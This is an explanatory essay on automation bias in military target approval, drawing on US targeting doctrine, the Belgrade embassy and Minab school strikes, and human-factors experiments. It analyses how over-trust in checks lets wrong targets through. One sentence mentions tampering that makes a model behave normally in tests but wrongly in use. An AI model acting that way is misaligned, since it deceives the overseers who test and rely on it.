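# Over-trust in automated validation checks by the people who approve military targets

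## How a target is approved and where automated checks enter

Before an armed force attacks a building, vehicle or person, someone with authority must approve it as a target. This approver is usually a commander or senior officer, and seldom gathers the evidence alone. Analysts, lawyers and planners prepare the case, and software increasingly checks it against intelligence databases, lists of protected sites and written rules. Approvers over-trust these checks when a pass leads them to examine a target less closely than the check justifies. Much of the research on this problem concerns pilots and medical staff who work with automated aids. The problem drew wider public attention in 2026, when critics asked what part software had played in a United States missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

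Two public documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the American procedure. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is doctrine for all the services, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) is a longer instruction on how staff build and check the file on each target. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported the instruction's disclosure and highlighted its warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies. The doctrine and the instruction both leave commanders room to adapt the steps, and both predate the language models that now summarise documents for targeting staff.

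### From nomination to signature

Suppose an analyst believes that a two-storey building on the edge of an army depot houses a communications centre. She proposes it as a target by submitting a nomination, which any command, service or agency may do. Staff open an electronic folder for the building's identity number, location, images and description, and later add the legal and planning material. They also give the building a code for its function. Under the 2016 instruction, the code for the depot as a whole is just a row of zeros, and each important facility inside it has a separate record with its own code. The building's record matters because the later steps start from it. A reviewer independent of the nominator then assesses whether the file meets the standard. The building becomes a candidate target if the file is complete; otherwise the file goes back with reasons.

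The next step is vetting, which reviews whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate, here whether the building really is a communications centre. The standard participants are the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They vote on nine elements of the file, including location, function, description and sourcing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed ten working days for a routine answer and at most 48 hours for an expedited one, and advised commands to send about 20 targets at a time so that the agencies could assess them properly.

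The two documents differ on how necessary vetting is. According to the 2016 instruction, its importance "cannot be overstated", and a commander who skips it may run a significantly greater operational risk. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff described vetting as an optional resource for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of having both civilian and military uses. They reasoned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention from the difficult cases. A building that raises no such concerns can therefore reach the approver without any outside agency having looked at it. The agencies' votes also do not bind the commander, who may attack a target despite their doubts.

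In validation, operations staff and lawyers take the file's description of the building as correct and judge whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated authority, typically a general or admiral, decides, though the joint force commander remains ultimately responsible. Validation happens twice, first for planning and again for engagement, because the circumstances around a target change. Legal reasoning cannot correct a factual error that vetting missed, so a lawyer who reads "communications centre" in the file may reason soundly and still conclude that a clinic is a lawful target.

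The no-strike list applies throughout these steps. It is a continuously updated list of places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. A listed site can lose its protection if an enemy uses it for military purposes, so a match requires a decision about whether the site is still protected.

Trained and certified staff then estimate the harm the attack may do to nearby civilians and civilian property, a step the doctrine calls collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision to strike must not rest on a mechanical calculation or on casualty figures alone. If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. The estimate chiefly concerns what surrounds the target, so it can be low even if the target itself is a clinic.

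Finally, planners merge the various commands' nominations into one prioritised list. The joint force commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan. Neither document provides for the commander to certify each building personally. Read together, they treat the signature as the commander's decision that the targets serve the objectives and that an attack is lawful on the information presented, and they hold the commander responsible for that decision. The signature does not attest that the commander has personally reviewed the photographs and reports. The duty to check targets continues after approval, and the force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective.

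Targets that appear during operations follow a shorter path, called dynamic targeting. Staff still have to validate the target, resolve restrictions and estimate civilian harm, but they may do these steps at the same time. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the sequence with a much shorter approval process.

### Where software enters

The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify targeting automation as decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. In 2018 no single tool covered the whole process, but one national database held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders. Having these records in one place makes many checks easy to program.

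| Step | What staff must establish | What software can do or assist |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Which building, where, and with what function | Search databases, assemble the folder, propose the building in the first place |
| Vetting | Whether the intelligence is accurate | Compare sources and images, flag a function code that contradicts the description |
| Validation | Whether the attack serves the objectives and is lawful | Find missing entries, report intelligence older than the permitted date |
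| No-strike check | Whether the building or a neighbour has protection | Match coordinates and identity numbers against the list |
| Civilian-harm estimate | What the weapon may do nearby | Model weapon effects, compare munitions |
| Approval | Whether to attack | Rank targets, display the results of earlier checks |

The doctrine describes the database searches, the automatic assembly of folders and the modelling of weapons as existing practice. The other checks could be run on the stored data. The simplest is an age check. Each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence on a listed target may be, and a program can compare the dates instantly. Once the intelligence is older than the limit, staff must notify the validation authority and remove the target, which should return to the list only after fresh vetting and validation.

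The 2016 instruction treats a facility's stored coordinates as a rough centre point, "for reference only", and requires staff to derive new ones if the point is more than a nautical mile from the facility's centre or does not plot on the facility at all. A search for matching coordinates that covers only the exact point could miss a protected building next door, while a wide search would flag many unrelated buildings.

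The Maven Smart System, Palantir-built software that the United States military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets, now performs several of these functions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws largely on unnamed sources, describes a program that combines satellite imagery, radar and human intelligence and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them, down to fuel and munitions, and it receives document summaries produced by language models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), United States forces reportedly used the system to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the campaign against Iran that began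 on 28 February 2026.

Software that proposes targets looks for things to attack and can mistakenly put a harmless building on the list, while software that clears targets looks for reasons to stop an attack and can fail to remove a harmless building already listed. Public discussion often fails to distinguish the two. Human Rights Watch, for example, sorts military uses of AI into autonomy, insight, decision-making and management. Checking tools have no separate category and would probably fall under insight, along with Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which draw inferences from data to classify people or objects.

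One product may also both propose a strike and supply part of its clearance. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm attached. When one target prepares to move, she asks for new options, and the same system returns a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised harm estimate for the commander and the lawyer to weigh. The memo concerns systems that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) does not cover.

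In an appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn targeting staff against the temptation to rely on it for expertise. They give the example of weather data that passes from machine to machine. The person who receives it may not know its weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may judge a risk using inaccurate or expired information.

### A pass, a flag or no message

An automated check can show the approver an explicit pass, a flag, or nothing at all. An explicit pass means the check ran and found no problem with the target, for example no listed site within the search radius. A flag indicates a problem, such as coordinates that fall on a school or a newest image that is too old.

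Clearance here means either an explicit pass or an empty screen, since both let the target move on. An empty screen is less informative, because it looks the same whether the check found nothing or never ran. Albergotti gives an example. Human reviewers look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they commonly send a target for detailed image comparison by computer only if they notice an anomaly. If nobody notices one, the comparison is never run and can't produce a warning. The 2016 instruction removes this ambiguity at one point in the process. Staff who find no civilian object within the first-level radius around a facility must write that in the folder, so a blank entry can't be taken to mean that they looked and found none.

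A false pass occurs when a check clears a target it should have stopped, either by showing a green mark or by raising no alert.

### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Suppose a target is described as a communications centre. The approver usually compares the description with the latest photograph of the building, but this time doesn't open the photograph because a mark on the screen indicates that the two match. This is automation bias even if the building is a communications centre and no harm follows, because the term refers to how the approver reached the decision.

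Relying on an automated check can lead to two kinds of error. One is an omission error, in which the approver fails to notice a problem because the software did not flag it. Suppose a clinic moved into the target building last spring but the no-strike list has no entry for it, so the screen shows no warning. The approver signs without looking at a recent photograph in the folder that shows ambulances at the door.

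A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation or a wrong alert. Here the software recommends the house next door as the communications centre because of a misplaced radio fix, and the approver follows the recommendation even though the photographs in the folder show a bakery. A wrong alert can also lead the approver to drop a valid target, if the software wrongly flags it as a school.

A false pass makes the omission error in particular more likely. When the software recommends a target, the approver can at least check that claim against the photographs. A false pass looks exactly like a correct one and points to nothing in the file that might be wrong. To find the clinic, the approver would have to start searching just when the screen gives a reason to stop. Human Rights Watch makes the related point that the person using a system may not be able to see that its inferences are unreliable.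 If the software first proposes the clinic as a target and then clears it, an approver who signs makes both errors, following a wrong recommendation and missing an unflagged problem.

### The approver and the process

One question is whether the approver catches fewer errors once software has cleared the target. Another is whether the software and approver together let more errors through. Arguments about automated checks often go wrong by answering one question with evidence about the other.

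A software check can make the overall process safer even if it makes the approver less careful, depending on how many wrong targets the software stops. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 wrong targets and an approver working without software stops 60 of them. A check's catch rate is the share of the wrong targets reaching it that it stops, so the approver's catch rate is 60 percent, and 40 wrong targets get through. Now suppose that a software check is added before the approver, who relaxes so much that their catch rate falls to 25 percent. If the software stops 80 of the 100, the approver stops 5 of the remaining 20, and 15 get through, far fewer than without software. If the software stops only 20, the approver stops 20 of the remaining 80, and 60 get through, more than without software.

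The number of wrong targets that get through also depends on how many enter the process. Software that cuts planning from days to minutes can send more nominations to the same approvers, and more wrong targets may then get through even if every check still catches the same share of them.

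## What a passed check shows and what it leaves open

A clearance is evidence that a target is sound, so an approver can reasonably look less hard at a target that has passed a good check. Whether the approver relaxes too much depends on how far the clearance should change their belief, which depends on how common wrong targets are among the nominations, what share of them the check stops, and what share of sound targets it stops by mistake.

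### Bayes' rule applied to a pass

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a clearance, it divides the wrong targets that pass by all the targets that pass, wrong and sound together. With W for a wrong target and S for a sound one:

P(W | pass) = P(pass | W) × P(W) / [P(pass | W) × P(W) + P(pass | S) × P(S)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(W | pass) is the probability that a target is wrong given that it passed. P(W) is the probability before the check, known as the base rate.

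In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. The check flags 80 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the sound ones, so it stops 16 wrong targets and 49 sound ones. Of the 935 targets that pass, 4 are wrong, or about 0.4 percent.

A pass should lower the approver's estimate of the chance of a wrong target from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 234. The approver then has good reason to be more confident, but not to treat the matter as settled.

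Passing the check is weaker evidence that a target is sound when more of the list is wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, perhaps because staff compiled the list in a hurry, the check passes 20 wrong targets and 855 sound ones, so 2.3 percent of the passed targets are wrong. A target that passed the check on the hurried list is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than an unchecked target on the careful list.

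### Errors the check cannot detect

With one assumption changed, ten of the 20 wrong targets on the original list are wrong because the database is out of date. A clinic, for instance, has moved into a building that the records still describe as a barracks. These nominations match the records, so the check passes all ten. It still flags 80 percent of the other ten, stopping 8 and missing 2.

| | Check can detect all 20 errors | Check can detect 10 of the 20 |
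|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets stopped | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong targets passed | 4 | 12 |
| Sound targets passed | 931 | 931 |
| Share of passed targets that are wrong | about 0.4% | about 1.3% |
| Catch rate over all wrong targets | 80% | 40% |

The approver's screen looks the same in both cases. A pass still lowers the risk of the errors that the check can detect, from 10 in 1,000 nominations to 2 in 943 passed targets. But the check does not detect outdated records, so all 10 of those in the 1,000 nominations are still among the 943 targets that pass. An approver with time to look for only one kind of error should look for outdated records, because they make up 10 of the 12 remaining errors.

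A developer could honestly report a catch rate of 80 percent for this check. Testing the check requires wrong targets, and the easiest to collect are errors someone has already recognised, such as mistyped coordinates. If the testers also take their correct answers from the database, they will count every outdated record as a correct target that rightly passed. The 80 percent then accurately measures the catch rate for known errors only.

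Testing on real cases helps, but Human Rights Watch notes that simulations and operational tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A list search that works well in a country whose records analysts update every month may work badly where nobody has updated them for years. The software can also change after the test. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary on Pentagon policy, criticises a requirement to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of release, because that may be too little time to learn how they fail. This concern applies far more to checks built on language models than to a simple comparison of coordinates.

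A check's catch rate is an average over the cases in the test, and an enemy who knows what the check looks for can choose cases that it misses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list false sensor data among the ways to mislead a decision-support system, along with tampering that makes a model behave normally in tests but wrongly in use. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, which is weaker evidence than a case from a fielded targeting system.

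The direct way to find the real catch rate is to investigate a random sample of passed targets from scratch, using sources the check did not use. This takes a lot of work because errors are rare. In the invented example with 12 wrong targets among 943, a random sample of 100 passed targets would contain none of the wrong ones about a quarter of the time.

### Missing records read as passes

A "no match found" result from a search of the no-strike list shows only that the list has no entry for the place searched. The building may be unprotected, or it may be a school that nobody added to the list.

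A no-strike list can easily lack a record for a protected building. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that governed these lists at the time, has staff begin a list by querying the national targeting database for certain function codes, such as those for hospitals, schools and embassies. It calls the result "rudimentary" and says commands are expected to add to it. If a school occupies a former barracks and the database still codes the building as a barracks, the query misses it. Unless the command adds it separately, a search of the list at the school's exact coordinates will find nothing.

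Other gaps come from how staff prioritize and maintain the records. Where no target list or designated area directs the work, analysts record protected sites in national capitals first, then in regional capitals, then in other cities in order of size, with places of fewer than 20,000 people last. If a protected site such as a clinic loses its protection because fighters use it, and shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the instruction advises commands to work towards removing the protected entry and keeping only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep the site under review. If they don't, and the clinic reopens, a search will find no protected entry. Units without access to the database receive the list by e-mail or other means, and may be searching an old copy.

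A check that finds no match is therefore stronger evidence in some places than in others. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 nominated buildings are protected sites. In the capital, the list contains 19 of the 20, so 1 of the 981 buildings with no match is protected. In a remote district, the list contains only 8, so 12 of the 992 buildings with no match are protected. The approver sees the same message in both places, but a building with no match is about twelve times as likely to be protected in the remote district.

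The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 is the best-documented case of a missing record. The United States believed it was attacking the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the Director of Central Intelligence's testimony to a House committee, the embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still placed it at the old site, about four miles away. So when staff searched for sensitive sites near the target, they found none. American officials had visited the new embassy several times, but nobody had entered its address in the databases.

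The CIA said that these databases exist to catalogue "targets not non-targets", and that keeping them current for cities around the world is impossible. Analysts focus on military sites, so gaps are likely to be most common among the places that a no-strike search is meant to find. Outdated data remained a problem after Belgrade. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising newspaper reporting, says that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that, in the Minab case, an analyst's 2019 remark about changes at the site was stored in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database.

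The 2015 instruction offers a partial remedy. Commands may put a site on the no-strike list before anyone has verified it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call this prudent if the site is at risk. The list then covers more real schools and clinics, but it also flags more buildings that turn out to be neither.

### Checks that share a source

Passing a second check adds little evidence if both checks read the same database. In the example with outdated records, a second program that reads those records can at best stop the two detectable errors that the first one missed, and the other ten pass again. The usual formula multiplies the checks' miss rates together, which is valid only if one check's misses are unrelated to the other's.

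Several reviews of the Belgrade target shared a source in this way. To turn a street address into coordinates, an intelligence officer used a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and he picked out the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. Reviewers at European Command and on the Joint Staff then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered in the database. This comparison could show that the two entries agreed but not that either was right, and the CIA called the process circular.

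Adding more databases did not help either. In a separate statement, the CIA said the reviews failed mainly because the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the mapping agency and European Command all lacked the embassy's correct location. The CIA had some interest in stressing the databases, since its own officer had made the original mistake. But it admitted that mistake just as plainly in its testimony, and said that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed it.

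Some government employees knew where the embassy was, some maps showed it, and a 1997 report gave the right address. Any of these would have been a more useful second check than another database search. For Minab, Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now favour an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Public maps have errors too, but probably not the same ones as a military database. An approver can judge what a second check adds by asking what would have to be wrong for a bad target to pass both.

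### Passing one test is not passing another

Each check answers a narrow question, and approvers can easily take the answer for a broader one.

| Result on the screen | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No match on the no-strike list | The list has no entry at the place searched | Whether the building is a military objective |
| Imagery is recent enough | The file contains a recent picture | Whether anyone has compared it with the record |
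| Low estimate of civilian harm | Few civilians are likely to be hurt around the target | Whether the target itself is what the file describes |
| File complete | Every required field has an entry | Whether the entries are true |

The no-strike search is the easiest check to read too much into. The core function codes in the 2015 instruction do not include homes, restaurants or markets, although the instruction treats all of these as protected sites and allows commands to add them. An ordinary house can therefore be missing from a list that staff have compiled correctly, and attacking it is still unlawful if it has no military use. The law also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) sets out. A list search can give a reason to stop, but it can't provide positive evidence that the building is a communications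 centre.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the images behind a civilian-harm estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver. According to a footnote, this rule does not imply any schedule for refreshing the database. A target can therefore meet the rule with a photograph from last month even if its description is ten years old.

Analysts estimate civilian harm on the assumption that the target has been correctly identified. The 2015 revision of the method reworded its first question to reflect that confirming the target's identity is not mainly the analyst's job. The approver may still read the resulting figure as a judgement on the whole strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn both analysts and commanders against treating these values as "ground truth".

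### When trusting a pass is reasonable

Checking less can be reasonable, although Rosen and Anderson-Samways list reduced verification among the results of over-trust. An approver who re-measured the distance to every listed hospital would repeat work that software does well and have less time to examine the photographs. We can call an approver's trust excessive only if we have a standard for how much trust the check deserves.

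The calculations above suggest defining over-trust as trust beyond what the check's coverage and catch rate support. Coverage means the kinds of error, the places and the dates for which the check has the information to detect a problem. By this standard, an approver can leave distance measurements to software that measures accurately, but over-trusts it by no longer asking whether the building in the photograph is a hospital that nobody listed.

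Over-trust in this sense, like automation bias, does not depend on how the strike turns out. In the version of the example where the check can detect every kind of error, 4 of the 935 passed targets are wrong. An approver who gave the pass its proper weight and still signed one of those 4 was unlucky. An approver who assumes that a pass rules out outdated records is over-trusting it, even if every target that day is sound. An approver can also trust a check too little, for example by ignoring a pass from a check with a good record of catching the error in question.

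Even after weighting a pass correctly, an approver still has to decide whether to look further, based on the harm a mistake would do and how long another look would take. A remaining 1 in 234 chance of a mistake may not justify sending a file back for ten days of vetting, but it easily justifies opening a photograph when the mistake could be an attack on a clinic. Human Rights Watch adds that a force can't use lack of time as an excuse if it cut the time for verification itself by choosing a faster method.

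To apply the standard, the approver must know what the check covers, and users and suppliers can understand this differently. In Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, officials familiar with the Minab investigation said some staff at United States Central Command expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir maintained that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide, and no catch rate could have made that reliance reasonable.

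Military rules require some of the necessary information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures meant to reduce civilian harm, including how reliable the supporting information is. The rules for the no-strike list require less. Each entry must include the method used to derive the coordinates, but need not include the date when someone last confirmed the building's use.

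## How a pass displaces the approver's own scrutiny

An approver can know what a check covers and still look less closely at a cleared file than they meant to. In the earlier example of the clinic missing from the no-strike list, the folder holds a photograph of ambulances at the door, but the screen shows a clearance. Experiments with automated aids suggest that the approver will consult less of the file, turn to other work, overlook an error they no longer expect, and give too little weight to any contrary evidence they do see. Military procedure also makes approval easier, because the approver has to explain refusing a cleared target but not approving it. The evidence is much better for the first three effects than for the underweighting of contrary evidence or the effect of procedure.

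The steps should be considered separately because they may need different remedies. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed the errors people make with computerised alerting systems, warn that calling the behaviour "over-reliance" encourages people to propose training or new procedures as the answer. Several mechanisms produce the behaviour, and training does not address all of them.

### Less information sought

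*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their symbol passed a point on a map, and watched gauges that sometimes drifted into a red zone. Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an aid that announced the events. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

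Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). In her discussion, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59 percent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screens.

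The students did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events, with a correlation of 0.44.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group. It got about eleven more right on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid was wrong. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid gave no prompt but not of the totals. In targeting terms, the human's catch rate fell, but the whole process let fewer errors through. With a less reliable aid, the process could have let more errors through than it did without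 one.

The size of the effect does not carry over to targeting. A gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away lost the chance to respond, whereas an approver can open the photograph at any time before signing. Skitka also scored students' responses rather than where they looked, so the claim that they stopped looking at the gauges is inferred from what they missed.

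In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested whether training could reduce automation bias. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Neither kind of training reduced the number of events students missed when the automation failed to alert them, which is the kind of error a false pass leads to. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result suggests that this conclusion is too broad for wrong instructions but holds for missed events.

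### Attention moves to other work

Approvers usually have more than one file to read. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how other work affects a person's monitoring of an automated system. In four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

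After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Constant reliability made people less attentive only when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

A search of the no-strike list is this kind of steady automation because it works the same way every day. An approver with forty files, a noon briefing and an unresolved legal question resembles the participants who had to fly an aircraft as well as monitor, while one with a single file and a free hour resembles those who only monitored.

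Shifting attention can be sensible and is one reason to buy the software. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes an ideal in which the system handles technical detail so that people can spend more time on larger questions, including compliance with the law of war.

That exchange is not automatic, though. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid steered no better than the unaided group and rated the work just as hard, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not improve their performance elsewhere. Targeting adds a further difficulty because one document can bear on several questions. An approver who turns to the legal analysis and leaves the photograph to the software also loses the evidence that would show whether the legal analysis is about the right building.

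### Rare errors are harder to see

An approver who does open the photograph may still fail to see what is in it, because people tend to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7 percent of the tools when 50 percent of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

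Wrong targets among cleared nominations may be rarer still, at about 0.4 percent in the earlier invented example. Any particular kind of error, such as nominating a clinic in a former barracks, is rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

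*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways rarity could cause misses. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before deciding they have found what they are looking for, or have their eyes drawn less to its features. An approver might therefore close the photograph after a glance, notice the white vehicles but take them for army vans, or look at the roof for antennas and never look at the door.

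Becker and colleagues' own experiments support the third explanation. Participants searched for two rare letters, T and O. The researchers added trials that contained one of the letters and showed participants afterwards where it was. These trials helped participants find the letter that appeared in them often, but helped much less with the other. Eye tracking indicated that participants looked at items that shared features with the letter they had recently seen, and did not inspect more of the display. On this account, an approver who has seen a hundred barracks and no clinics is poorly prepared to see a clinic, and an order to search harder would not change that. Becker and colleagues also cite unsuccessful attempts to reduce misses by showing people in real time which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

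Earlier studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students, but it depends on the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and gives the fairly easy task as one possible reason. Some researchers have also suggested that some of the misses happen because people press "absent" by mistake, out of habit. An approver might notice a row of ambulances even without having seen one in a target folder before, but a faded emblem on a roof is closer to what the experiments tested.

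### Contrary evidence and the cost of refusing

Next, the approver sees the ambulances and explains them away. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though accurate gauges contradicted them. They may have seen the gauges and discounted them, or they may not have looked before pressing the button. Skitka raises both explanations, but her flight experiments cannot distinguish between them.

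Experiments with mammograms are a closer comparison, because participants must look at the image to do the task. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, also tested something very like a pass on a screen. Students judged 300 breast images, 30 of which contained a cancer, with the help of simulated detection software. In two of the four experiments, a message appeared beside the image only when the software suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image carried a message, such as "Cancer Absent". Only 10 of the 190 images with no warning or an "absent" message contained a cancer, so either result was some evidence that an image was clear. But participants relied on the software too much in all versions. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as a warning.

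This suggests that an approver may scrutinize a target less when the screen shows a green mark than when it shows nothing, although the drawback of an empty screen is that the check may never have run. The study compared separate groups of students, and one image in ten contained a cancer, which is far higher than the share of targets that should be wrong in a working process.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), some participants searched each image before the software's markings appeared. They missed fewer cancers than participants who saw the markings from the start, and raised no more false alarms. If people mainly discounted their own findings once they saw the software's answer, delaying that answer should have helped little. The result fits better with the earlier steps, in which the software's output cuts the search short.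 Discounting may well happen too, but the case for it as a separate step is weaker.

The institutional step follows from how approval works, not from an experiment. An approver can sign without accounting for what they read, but one who refuses a cleared target has to give reasons, similar to the reviewer who returns an incomplete file. The staff will want to know what is wrong with a building that passed every check, and the approver may have only a doubt about some white vehicles. Turning that doubt into a reason takes more searching, which the pass has made seem unnecessary.

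Kahn expects militaries to hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, much as they already do when ships run aground. A commander who fears an inquiry has a reason to read the file even after a pass. However, an inquiry follows only if somebody discovers the error, often long after the strike, while an approver who refuses a target faces questions the same day. If an inquiry does come, the approver can also cite the record of passed checks in their defense.

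### Why a pass works through reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when it sounds, and reliance is taking no action while it is silent. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) gives the example of a smoke detector, which people comply with when they leave the building because it went off and rely on when they stay inside because it did not. An approver complies with the software by stopping a strike because of a flag and relies on it by signing because no flag appeared, so a false pass causes harm through reliance.

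The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because different software errors affect each. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had people fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. They linked an aid's false alarms to compliance and its misses to reliance. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, found the same pattern among 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision warning system. Participants complied less with a system prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, and relied less on the one prone to misses.

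Their trust ratings fell by a similar amount in both cases. According to Yamani, one of the researchers, trust accounted statistically for part of the effect on compliance but not for the effect on reliance. If this holds for approvers, asking them how much they trust the software would reveal little about how closely they read a cleared file. The students who underrated their flight aid still missed the events it failed to announce, which suggests the same thing.

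Two features of the drone study limit how far its results apply to targeting. The imperfect aids were right only 70 percent of the time, and Yamani himself calls such error rates unrealistically high. Jackson and colleagues also made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, so participants had a fair chance to learn from both, which approvers do not have. If software wrongly flags a barracks as a school, an analyst may catch the error within the hour and the approver hears about it, but if it wrongly passes a school, the approver finds out only if someone investigates the strike. Approvers' compliance with flags can therefore decline with experience while their reliance on passes stays intact.

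The base rate makes this worse. In the earlier invented example, only 16 of the check's 65 flags were right, compared with 931 of its 935 passes. An approver would therefore learn to doubt the flags and accept the passes, even if they found out the truth about every target.

### When a better check leaves a worse user

A check that catches a larger share of wrong targets leaves fewer among those it passes, so the approver goes longer between errors and has less reason to expect one. The rare-target experiments suggest that approvers will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Some of this drop in scrutiny is reasonable, since a pass from a better check deserves more weight. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence that better checks reduce scrutiny than it may appear, because it compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied,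 and people also became complacent when reliability was constant but low.

Whether a decline in the approver's scrutiny matters depends on which errors the software can detect. Suppose a check stops 80 of 100 wrong targets and the approver stops half of the remaining 20, so 10 get through. If an improved check stops 90, the approver could sign every file unread and the same number would get through.

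Now suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong targets are wrong because of outdated records, which neither version of the check can detect. The first version stops 40 of the other 50 and leaves 60. The approver again stops half of those, so 30 get through. The improved version stops 45 and leaves 55. If the approver's catch rate slips from 50 to 45 percent, about 30 wrong targets get through, as before. If it slips to 25 percent, about 41 do.

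| | First version | Improved version, approver slips to 45% | Improved version, approver slips to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets the software stops | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong targets left for the approver | 60 | 55 | 55 |
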